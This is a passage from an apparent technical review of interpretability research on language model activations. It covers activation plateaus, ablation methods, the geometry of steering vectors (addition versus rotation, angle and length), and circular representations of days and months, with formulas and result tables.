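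Straight paths also pass through shorter vectors, and this shortening could itself disturb the later layers. Janiak and colleagues expected most such paths to stay close to the usual length because the space has so many dimensions. The midpoints of Gaussian latents showed the opposite for unrelated vectors, so their expectation holds only if the activations have a lot in common. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, avoided the problem by moving along an arc and keeping the length between those of the two endpoints. They still found plateaus in GPT-2 Large, so shortening can't fully explain them.

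They also found that each layer flattens the plateaus further. Freezing the output of the attention components along the path left the plateaus in place, but freezing the small networks that process each token separately removed them.

How far an activation can move before leaving its plateau depends on the direction. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that moves towards other real activations had an effect sooner than random moves, but Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because of problems with the baseline. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in six models towards difference-in-means vectors for concepts such as wealth and gender, and recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer passed a threshold.

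Mixtures of two concept vectors needed a larger angle than the vectors alone. In their model, if two directions are equally sensitive, the sine of the angle for an equal mixture is larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

where p is a number that they fit to the data. They found p ≈ 2.3 for difference-in-means vectors, which makes the factor about 1.05. For random directions p was about 2, which means that mixing makes no difference. The later layers do seem to treat difference-in-means directions as special, but the effect is small. One of the six models was Gemma-2-9B, so the exception that Janiak and colleagues noted may not apply to every Gemma model.

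Plateaus can also help test artificial activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors. These activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones, even though they combined vectors that the autoencoder had learned from real data.

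In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real activations with synthetic ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The two sets therefore have the same average squared length and the same average squared Mahalanobis distance. Sensitivity at a single point did not distinguish them either, because small changes to either kind of activation had little effect.

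The later layers still processed real and synthetic activations differently. Real activations usually grew somewhat longer as they passed through a few layers, while synthetic ones often shrank. Finlayson and colleagues measured how well this change in length alone separated the two sets, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. At the best layer, the score reached 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. Pairs of real activations also had a band of high sensitivity between them, which pairs of synthetic ones lacked.

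An activation can therefore have a normal length and a normal Mahalanobis distance, and the rest of the network can still process it abnormally. These synthetic activations were drawn at random, though, so a class mean might behave differently.

### Mean ablation

Researchers also replace activations with averages to find out what a component does. To ablate a component, such as an attention head, they replace its output with something uninformative and measure how much the model's predictions change. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. Shinkle and Heimersheim froze components this way, at their average over the path.

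The usual argument for replacing an activation with its mean rather than with zero is that zero is arbitrary. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant, such as generic grammar processing, so the model stays closer to its usual activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

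But the mean can also be an input that the later layers never receive. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the rest, and a later layer computes

max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, −x − 0.5)

The result is 0.5 for both values that x actually takes, but 0 for their mean. Mean ablation would make this component look important, even though the later layer gives the same result whichever of the two values it receives. Resample ablation, which inserts the component's output from another randomly chosen prompt, would correctly show no effect.

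Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways replacing a component's activation can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needs, and only this kind of damage shows how much the component matters. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

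To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant a* that least disturbs the model's predictions:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x)

M(x) is the model's normal prediction for prompt x, and M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output set to a. Gradient descent starts with a at the mean and improves it. No method that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. Such a method either uses one constant or picks constants at random, and the average damage from random constants can't be lower than the damage from the best of them.

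They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. For each method, the table gives the rank correlation with this reference across components and, for the median component, the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from that method.

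| Ablation method | Correlation with counterfactual | Optimal damage as share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

Li and Janson's argument implies that, for the median component, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation was spoofing, because a different constant avoided that damage without carrying any information about the prompt.

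Resampling falls even further short of the optimal constant, although it inserts the component's real outputs. An output from another prompt can carry the wrong name or contradict what the other components carry, so the model's combined state may be unrealistic even when each part is realistic on its own. The optimal constant need not be close to any real output. It does little damage by construction, so its closer agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence for it.

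### The validity-decay model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use the activation manifold to explain why strong steering makes a model's text incoherent. They assume that, on inputs the model handles well, its activations lie near some low-dimensional set. They also assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from this set. At steering strength m, the average validity D(m) is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as steering gets stronger. For m ≥ 0 they choose the formula

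D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

and for negative m the same formula with separate constants. Here m₊ is where the line of steering meets the manifold, L₊ sets how far steering can go before validity drops, and p₊ sets how steeply it drops. With m₊ = 0, L₊ = 4 and p₊ = 1, validity is 0.5 at m = 2, 0.2 at m = 4 and 0.1 at m = 6.

To test this, they use pairs of answers to the same question, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility, which is meant to capture coherent and relevant output, is log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the sum of the two probabilities. The model predicts

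utility = βᵤD(m) + bᵤ

preference = (αm + βₚ)D(m) + bₚ

with D fitted separately for each. Preference therefore rises almost linearly at first, until the loss of validity outweighs the effect of pushing further. With the constants above and βₚ = 0, it peaks at m = 2 and then falls back.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to several kinds of intervention in two models. The table gives R² for difference-in-means vectors, where 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than predicting the average, and negative values are worse. The last two columns give R² on test examples for curves fitted on training examples and applied unchanged.

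| Model and dataset | Utility, training fit | Utility, fresh fit to test data | Utility, training curve on test data | Preference, training curve on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | −0.14 |
| Gemma, power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, AxBench concepts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
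| Qwen, AxBench concepts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The utility formula fits the data very well, but this is weak evidence for a manifold. The formula has up to eight adjustable constants, and the measured curves are mostly smooth with a single peak near zero, so many other formulas would probably fit as well. The transfer to test examples is more impressive because it shows that steering strength affects utility predictably in most of these cases. It doesn't show that distance from a manifold causes the effect, since Xu and colleagues never measure that distance. For interventions that change the model's weights, transfer was sometimes very poor, with R² as low as −3.07 for utility.

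The measure of utility falls whenever the two prepared answers become less likely, even when the model switches to a coherent third answer.

In some cases, a small amount of steering raised utility. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may not have been exactly on the "utility manifold". In this explanation, the manifold has become the set of activations that give the best output. That set differs from the set of naturally occurring activations, which by definition includes every unsteered activation.

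### Useful vectors off the manifold

Staying on the manifold may not matter if a vector changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. It is also unclear how to check whether an activation is on the manifold, since we can't determine exactly where the manifold ends from a finite sample. Natural activations depend on the input texts, and adversarial prompts produce real activations too.

Much of the evidence supports this objection. Li and Janson's constants work well even though they need not resemble real outputs. Xu and colleagues used their account to design a new way of training steering vectors, but the training does not involve a manifold. It rewards the model for preferring the intended answer while keeping both prepared answers likely. In Gemma, this raised a power-seeking score from 1.87 to 3.62 out of 4, compared with 2.95 for the difference in means.

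Later layers may also repair some of the damage. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations into Llama, their growth in length became more like that of real activations with each layer. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers pull activations into basins, regions where nearby activations move closer together.

Some evidence suggests that models can register such disturbances. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) put two copies of a sentence in a prompt and disturbed the activations of one. Models could locate the disturbed copy, and the probability they assigned to its words did not explain this ability. The paper speculates that models track how far off-manifold the activations are.

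The objection is weaker against tests that use only the later layers, because these don't require a map of the manifold. Finlayson and colleagues used such a test to improve steering from English to Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered with the difference in means between the two languages. For each token, they searched along this direction for a second basin and chose the strength that would put the activation at the basin's least sensitive point. The table gives the percentage of steered tokens whose most likely next token was Chinese or clearly non-Chinese (the rest were neutral, such as punctuation).

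| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Non-Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in means | 59.23 | 17.16 | 58.61 | 18.74 |
| Best fixed strength | 68.07 | 11.18 | 74.81 | 8.18 |
| Strength chosen from basins | 69.10 | 10.55 | 77.94 | 6.61 |
| Best strength for each token | 79.13 | 4.43 | 82.36 | 3.92 |

The plain difference in means already worked for most tokens, and tuning its strength helped much more than locating the basins. Locating the basins improved results by a further 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 on other web text. Some of this gain may come from using a different strength for each token, which the fixed methods could not do.

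## What adding a mean vector does to angle and length

The strength of a steering vector is hard to choose partly because it controls two effects. Adding the vector turns the activation towards the concept and also changes the activation's length. The size of each effect depends on the activation as well as the vector.

Let x be an activation of length r, and let s be the steering vector scaled to length 1. The concept score c is the cosine between the two:

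c = (x · s) / r

Steering adds a multiple of s, so the new activation is y = x + as. (If s comes from a difference-in-means vector v, then a is the strength α times the length of v.) Because s has length 1, expanding the square gives

‖y‖² = r² + 2arc + a²

The new length is therefore √(r² + 2arc + a²). The component of y along s is rc + a, so the new score is

c′ = (rc + a) / √(r² + 2arc + a²)

Suppose r = 100 and c = 0. Reaching a score of 0.7 requires a ≈ 98, which lengthens the activation to about 140. A score of 0.3 requires only a ≈ 31 and adds less than 5% to the length, while a score of 0.9 requires a ≈ 206 and more than doubles it. If the activation points away from the concept, adding the vector shortens the activation at first. With r = 100 and c = −0.3, adding 60 raises the score to +0.3 and leaves the length at 100.

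The same added vector gives different scores to different tokens. The table shows the effect of adding a vector of size 98.

| Length before | Score before | Length after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 110 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0 | 140 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0 | 223 | 0.44 |
| 100 | −0.3 | 117 | 0.58 |
| 100 | +0.3 | 160 | 0.80 |

This matters little if lengths vary by about 8%, as they do at the last prompt token in several Llama and Qwen models. Activations of length 92 and 108 would get scores of 0.73 and 0.67. But the very long activation at the first token of a prompt would barely turn. Activations also get longer from layer to layer, so a strength that works at one layer may be far too weak at a later one. The same α also produces a smaller turn when cancellation has shortened the mean vector.

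### Ways to set angle and length separately

Let w be the direction of the part of x that is perpendicular to s, scaled to length 1. Then

x = r(cs + √(1 − c²) w)

The table lists six ways to steer x, all of which keep it in the plane that contains x and s. γ is the target score, θ is the initial angle between x and s, and Δ is a fixed angle of rotation.

| Method | New activation | Keeps length? | Same score for every token? |
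|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | x + as | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | r(x + as) / ‖x + as‖ | Yes | No |
| Addition with size set per token | x + as, where a = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c) | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a fixed score | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) w) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | r(cos θ′ s + sin θ′ w), where θ′ = max(θ − Δ, 0) | Yes | No |
| Rotation with a length factor β | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) w) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

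The formula for the size per token follows because adding a multiple of s doesn't change the part perpendicular to s, which has length r√(1 − c²). For the score to be γ, the component along s must be γ/√(1 − γ²) times that length, so a is this required component minus the existing one, rc.

Rotation at constant length has to shrink the perpendicular part, which contains everything in the activation other than the concept. In the example with r = 100 and c = 0, rotating to a score of 0.7 reduces this part from 100 to 71, while addition leaves it at 100.

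Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, gave an early argument for keeping the length constant. They observed that activations in the same layer have roughly the same length, and argued that a large added vector breaks this pattern and can produce gibberish, while a small one may do too little. Their method trains a linear probe to separate desirable from undesirable activations and reflects each undesirable activation across the probe's boundary. A small network then predicts an angle φ. If x′ is the reflection of x and ψ is the angle between them, the result is

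[sin(ψ − φ) x + sin φ x′] / sin ψ

This is the spherical interpolation formula used with image generators, so the length stays at r. On TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions, the method raised Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy from 29.6% to 51.8%, while an additive method reached 33.7%. In a Mistral model the gain was under one point. Constant length can't be the main reason for the large gain in Llama, because reflection alone also preserves length, yet accuracy fell back to about 30% without the angle network.

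In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) based their argument on RMSNorm, which most current transformers apply before each attention component and each per-token network. RMSNorm divides the activation by the root-mean-square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number. The component therefore receives the activation's direction but not its length.

Their method rotates activations in a plane that is the same for every token. One axis, b₁, is a difference-in-means direction. The other, b₂, comes from the main way in which that direction varies across layers. If P(x) is the part of x that lies in the plane, rotating it to an angle θ from b₁ gives

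y = x − P(x) + ‖P(x)‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

This leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. But the highest concept score it can reach is ‖P(x)‖/r, which is low if little of the activation lies in the plane.

An activation's length still matters with RMSNorm, because each component adds its output to the residual stream, which RMSNorm leaves at its original length. A longer activation is therefore harder for the remaining layers to change. If a later component adds a perpendicular vector of length 20, it turns an activation of length 100 by about 11 degrees, but one of length 140 by only about 8 degrees.

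Many comparisons between rotation and addition also vary something besides length. In *Spherical Steering* (2026), You, Deng and Chen proposed rotating activations directly towards a concept, with a gate that controls when to intervene. As *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, the method rotates an activation only if it is close enough to the opposite of the concept direction. In the form used by *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the gate's score simplifies to −tanh(κc), where c is the concept score. With κ = 20, the gate's score rises from −0.76 to +0.76 as c falls from 0.05 to −0.05, so the gate is close to an on–off switch.

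A gated method, which leaves some activations unchanged, may do less damage for that reason, regardless of how it affects length. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* matched the strength of different steering directions on neutral text, but some of them then had a larger effect on the task because of the gate. The paper did not test rotation without the gate, so it could not separate the effects of the two.

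In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a rotation method for safety steering worked better on harmful prompts than a matched additive version that did not preserve length. This is evidence for rotation, but the additive version moved along a tangent to the sphere, which turns an activation less than an arc of the same length does. The smaller angle could explain part of the difference.

### The angle–norm study

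Aparin and Gaintseva compared all six methods using the same concept directions and no gate. They steered the same seven models (1 billion to 70 billion parameters) and at the same depth (75%) as in their measurements of length. Their four datasets covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). Each concept direction was the difference in means over 256 pairs, scaled to length one.

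The first experiment tested whether the length of an activation carries information about the concept. It compared three linear probes, trained on raw activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on length alone. Accuracy on raw and scaled activations differed by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Length alone gave between 45.2% and 57.9%, close to chance.

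This is unsurprising in the Llama and Qwen models because lengths at the last prompt token vary so little that scaling hardly changes anything. Gemma is a better test because its lengths vary widely. The result held there too, although its probes were weaker overall (58% to 75%).

Next, they tested rotation to a fixed score against addition with its size set for each token. The two methods produce the same direction and differ only in length. Both performed similarly at low scores. At high scores, rotation did much more damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text and to its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Rotation and addition had about the same effect on the concept on average.

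To find out how much length matters, they rotated activations to a fixed score and multiplied their length by a factor β. They measured damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. A perplexity ratio of 2 means the steered model gives each token, on average, half the probability the unsteered model does. The last two columns give the change in the task score, in percentage points.

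| Target score | Perplexity ratio, β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a score of 0.7, a 20% increase in length cut the perplexity ratio by a factor of 1.8. The longest setting was best in all 70 folds (runs on separate splits of the data) at this score, and in 62 of 70 at a score of 0.5. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with its ratio at 0.7 falling from 453.1 to 281.6.

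However, a model whose perplexity has risen 83.5 times is no more usable than one whose perplexity has risen 151.8 times. Steering this hard also gave worse task results than a score of 0.3, where length made almost no difference. Length matters most at 0.5, where the ratio fell from 7.98 to 6.21, but even there the task gained only about one point over 0.3. In practice, I think the choice of angle matters much more than length.

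Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length limits how much it can hold, so a strongly steered activation must be longer to hold both the concept and the rest of the context. This fits the geometry, because rotating an activation toward the concept at constant length shrinks its other components. Another possibility is that the remaining layers respond badly to the unusual direction, and a longer activation limits how much their outputs can change it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

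Neither explanation easily accounts for another of their results. Plain and rescaled addition produce vectors that differ only in length, and the two methods behaved similarly at every strength. Rotation by a fixed angle preserves length, like rescaled addition, but raised perplexity far more.

The first token of the text may be part of the reason. In the Llama and Qwen models, adding a vector of fixed size hardly turns the first token's activation, but rotation turns it as far as any other token's. Adding a vector whose size is set for each token also turns it as far as the others. Aparin and Gaintseva steered every position and did not report a test that excluded the first token, so this explanation is still a guess.

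Angle and length don't fully determine the damage either. After an activation was rotated to the target score, turning its perpendicular direction w by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) while keeping the score and length fixed raised perplexity by a further 22% to 23% on average.

These results undermine the argument that steering must preserve length. Its supporters were right that the concepts tested are encoded in direction, but that does not mean the original length is best after a large turn. Steering also caused severe damage even when it preserved length, so the decline in validity at high strengths, which Xu and colleagues modelled with a single strength parameter, must come largely from the change of direction.

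Recent methods still restore the original length. Dalili and colleagues model activations as points on a sphere because natural lengths vary little in their models. Their method also multiplies the steering strength for each activation by 1/(1 + exp(2κc)), so it steers less when the concept score is already high. This scaling directly addresses the differences between tokens and would work with addition as well as rotation.

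All these experiments used one layer per model and directions from differences in means. The largest length factor tested, 1.2, worked best at high scores, so the best factor could be higher.

### Why one vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Different starting lengths and scores explain some of the variation between inputs. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the perpendicular direction matters too. They still assume that each concept has a fixed direction, but not that independent concepts have perpendicular directions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

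For a given input, the difference between the activation that would express the target concept and the model's actual activation is the axis of a cylinder. This difference is a sum of contributions from several concepts, each with a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel because the contributions add up to a vector along the axis.

Suppose the difference for one input is (10, 0), the sum of (6, 3) from the target concept and (4, −3) from another concept. A steering vector averaged over many inputs will usually deviate from this input's axis. An upward deviation adds relatively more of the target concept, while a downward one adds more of the other concept and may suppress the target. Gao and colleagues call the favourable range of perpendicular directions a sensitive sector.

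But the contributions could equally have been (6, −3) and (4, 3). The difference is still (10, 0), but now the downward deviation helps. So the difference vector alone isn't enough to tell which sector is favourable. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that no rule using only the difference vector and the steering vector can predict the outcome. Their theorem leaves open whether other information, such as the activation itself, could predict it.

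They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics in Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B, and repeated the main tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A language model labeled each output as normal, showing the concept, or corrupted. Its labels matched one human annotator's on 94% of 102 outputs.

In one test, they split each steering vector into a part along the input's axis and a perpendicular part, then gradually removed the perpendicular part. The more they removed, the more strength it took for the concept to appear and for the text to become incoherent. This matches their prediction, but removing part of a vector also shortens it. If the vector's cosine with the axis is 0.3, removing the whole perpendicular part shortens it by 70%. The perpendicular part may also contain some of the concept, since the difference for a single input is a noisier estimate of the concept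 than an average over 100 pairs.

Another test compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. Inputs with similar difference vectors did not start to show the concept at similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034 in Gemma, not statistically significant). The hypothesis predicts this result, but noise or any other cause that the difference vectors don't capture could also produce it. The result is compatible with Braun's finding that datasets whose difference vectors agree more closely steer better, because Braun compared whole datasets and this test compared individual inputs.

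Gao and colleagues provide more direct evidence by mapping the cylinder around individual inputs. For each input, they optimised 20 steering vectors of different lengths and used principal components to find an axis and a perpendicular plane. They then measured the loss at 30 angles around the axis. The loss is low when the model favours the target output over its original one. In some examples, the concept appeared early at favourable angles and later, or only briefly, at unfavourable ones. In another, a large enough push produced the concept at every angle.

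Three components captured 95% of the variance in the optimised vectors on average. That is weak support for a cylinder, because the optimisation started all 20 vectors in the same direction. A control with random directions is more convincing:

| Measure | Optimised directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 38.72 | 39.80 |
| Range of average loss along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
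| Range of average loss around the axis | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The angle around the axis matters more for optimised directions than for random ones, but changing it has only about a twelfth of the effect of moving along the axis. Averaging may hide larger effects on individual inputs, but these figures don't show that sectors are the main reason steering fails.

Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that no one can verify directly, because the true concept directions are unknown. They also did not test a simpler explanation, that the differences between inputs come from the length or starting score of each activation. The hypothesis still gives each concept one fixed direction, so it does not cover concepts whose values lie on a circle.

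## Days and months arranged in a circle

If the days of the week lie on a ring, the step from one day to the next changes direction around the ring. With seven evenly spaced days, the step from Monday to Tuesday points about 154 degrees away from the step from Friday to Saturday, so a vector that moves Monday towards Tuesday moves Friday away from Saturday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found rings like this in two language models. They were testing the assumption that every feature lies along a single line, but kept the rest of the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation is a sum of a few features.

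### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Plotting any two features against each other gives a two-dimensional cloud, but that doesn't make them one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The feature is then separable. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
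- The examples form two groups that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of them. The feature is then a mixture. Their example is breeds of dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

The condition for a mixture can be written as

p(a, b) = w p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

where w is the share of examples in the group with b = 0, and δ(b) puts all of that group's probability at zero. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

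Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the conditions with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = the minimum of I(a; b) over all rotations

where I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. Despite the name, a low score means that the feature is separable. The mixture index is

M(f) = the maximum over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²] )

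In two dimensions, v and c define a line. The mixture index is the largest share of examples that lie close to any one line, where "close" means within ε times the root-mean-square distance of all examples from that line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

For ideal shapes, both scores follow from the definitions. In the second row, half the examples lie on each line, with normally distributed positions.

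| Shape | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian cloud | 0 | 8% |
| Two lines crossing at right angles | 1 | Over 50% |
| Continuous ring | Infinite | 22% |
| Seven evenly spaced points on a ring | 1.95 | 29% |

The cloud is separable and the crossed lines are a mixture, but the ring is neither. It is not separable because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, however the ring is rotated. Nor is it a mixture, since even the line with the most examples close to it, which runs just inside the ring's edge, has only 22% of them.

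Seven exact points are a mixture by the strict definition, and therefore reducible, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the examples. The scores, however, measure reducibility by degree. Engels and colleagues note that examples between the days would lower the mixture index further, but they don't require any. Because the scores describe only how activations are distributed, the researchers separately tested whether models use the circle.

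### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features without choosing the concepts in advance. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many dictionary vectors to rebuild an activation. Two vectors can span the plane of a ring, but nearly every point on the ring would then need both, so the penalty favours a larger set of vectors spread around the ring, with only a few active for any point. Neighbouring vectors in this set have high cosine similarity, so clustering the dictionary by cosine similarity should group them.

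The method has three steps:

1. Cluster the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild each recorded activation from the vectors in one cluster, leaving out all the others. Skip activations that use no vector from the cluster.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt activations, then plot them in pairs or compute the two indices.

The researchers first tried this on artificial data, where each point lay on one of two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space. The clusters matched the two planes, and the rebuilt points reproduced both circles almost exactly.

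Researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. Three contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the dictionary at layer 8 had 65,536 vectors, too many for the same clustering algorithm. They instead linked each vector to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters and found circles for days and months.

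After looking at so many plots, a researcher might find some patterns by chance. This could be true of the days, because seven labels can be ordered around a circle in only 360 ways if rotations and reflections count as the same. Twelve months can be ordered in almost 20 million ways, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for their order. In Mistral's circles, "weekend" also fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

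Engels and colleagues then ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, averaging both indices over several pairs of components. Days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Combining the indices differently put them 8th, 105th and 12th. The indices are useful for narrowing a search, but a high rank doesn't guarantee an interpretable shape. Engels and colleagues could not say whether they had failed to understand other high-scoring clusters or few interpretable multi-dimensional features exist.

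The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, meaning how strongly the whole feature was active, and the circle's radius grew with it. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone. An idealised version is

f = s(u + r cos θ e₁ + r sin θ e₂)

where s is the intensity, u points along the cone's axis, e₁ and e₂ span the plane of the circle, r sets the width of the cone, and θ gives the day. If all seven days are equally common and equally intense, the cosines and sines average to zero and the mean is su. This vector could still work well for detecting or adding "a day of the week", but it says nothing about which day.

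Calling such a feature nonlinear can be misleading. After an earlier version of the paper started a debate about the term, Engels and colleagues explained that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. They are nonlinear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. Two weighted sums of the activation's coordinates can recover cos θ and sin θ, so a linear probe can read the day. The usual sum of features also survives if each feature gets its own small subspace instead of a single direction:

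x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here each fᵢ is a short list of coordinates, such as a position on a circle, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in the activation space.

### How a circle follows from similarity

A circle appears whenever the similarity between days depends only on how far apart they are in the week and falls off smoothly with that distance. Suppose each day has a vector of length 1, and take the dot product of two vectors as their similarity. Let it be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.2 for days two steps apart and 0 for days three steps apart. The first two rows of the similarity matrix are then

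| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tuesday | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

The eigenvectors of the similarity matrix give the days' coordinates along a set of perpendicular axes. An eigenvector here is a list of seven numbers that the matrix multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Number the days j = 0 to 6, write g₀ to g₃ for the four similarities, and try the list cos(2πkj/7) for some whole number k. Multiplying row i of the matrix by this list gives

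g₀ cos(2πki/7) + the sum over s = 1, 2, 3 of gₛ[cos(2πk(i + s)/7) + cos(2πk(i − s)/7)]

Because cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) = 2 cos A cos B, this equals λₖ cos(2πki/7), with

λₖ = g₀ + 2g₁ cos(2πk/7) + 2g₂ cos(4πk/7) + 2g₃ cos(6πk/7)

The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ. The same argument works for sines, so k = 1, 2 and 3 each give a pair of axes with the same eigenvalue. For k = 0, the cosines are all 1 and the sines are all 0, which leaves a single constant axis.

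| k | Pattern over the week | Eigenvalue | Number of axes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 2.60 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 | One cycle | 1.66 | 2 | 47% |
| 2 | Two cycles | 0.37 | 2 | 11% |
| 3 | Three cycles | 0.17 | 2 | 5% |

The eigenvalues, each counted once per axis, add up to 7, the total squared length of the seven vectors. On the two axes for k = 1, day j has the coordinates

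√(2λ₁/7) (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

which place the week in order around a circle of radius 0.69. The faster patterns bend this circle into the other dimensions.

Over a full week, every cosine and sine pattern sums to zero. The average of the seven days therefore keeps only the constant part, which holds 37% of the total squared length, and loses the circle, which holds 47%. The average has length √0.37, or 0.61. Principal component analysis subtracts this average first, so the circle accounts for 75% of the remaining squared length and dominates the plot.

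This happens only if similarity falls with distance. If every pair of different days instead had the same similarity, 0.27 (the average in the example above), the mean would still have length 0.61, but the other six eigenvalues would all be 0.73. The days would be equally far apart, with no order, and no plane would stand out.

### Where the similarities come from

The calculation leaves open why a network would give neighbouring months or days similar vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words appear near each other in text. They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from these co-occurrences. Earlier work had shown that the vectors encode the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries are approximately

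log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

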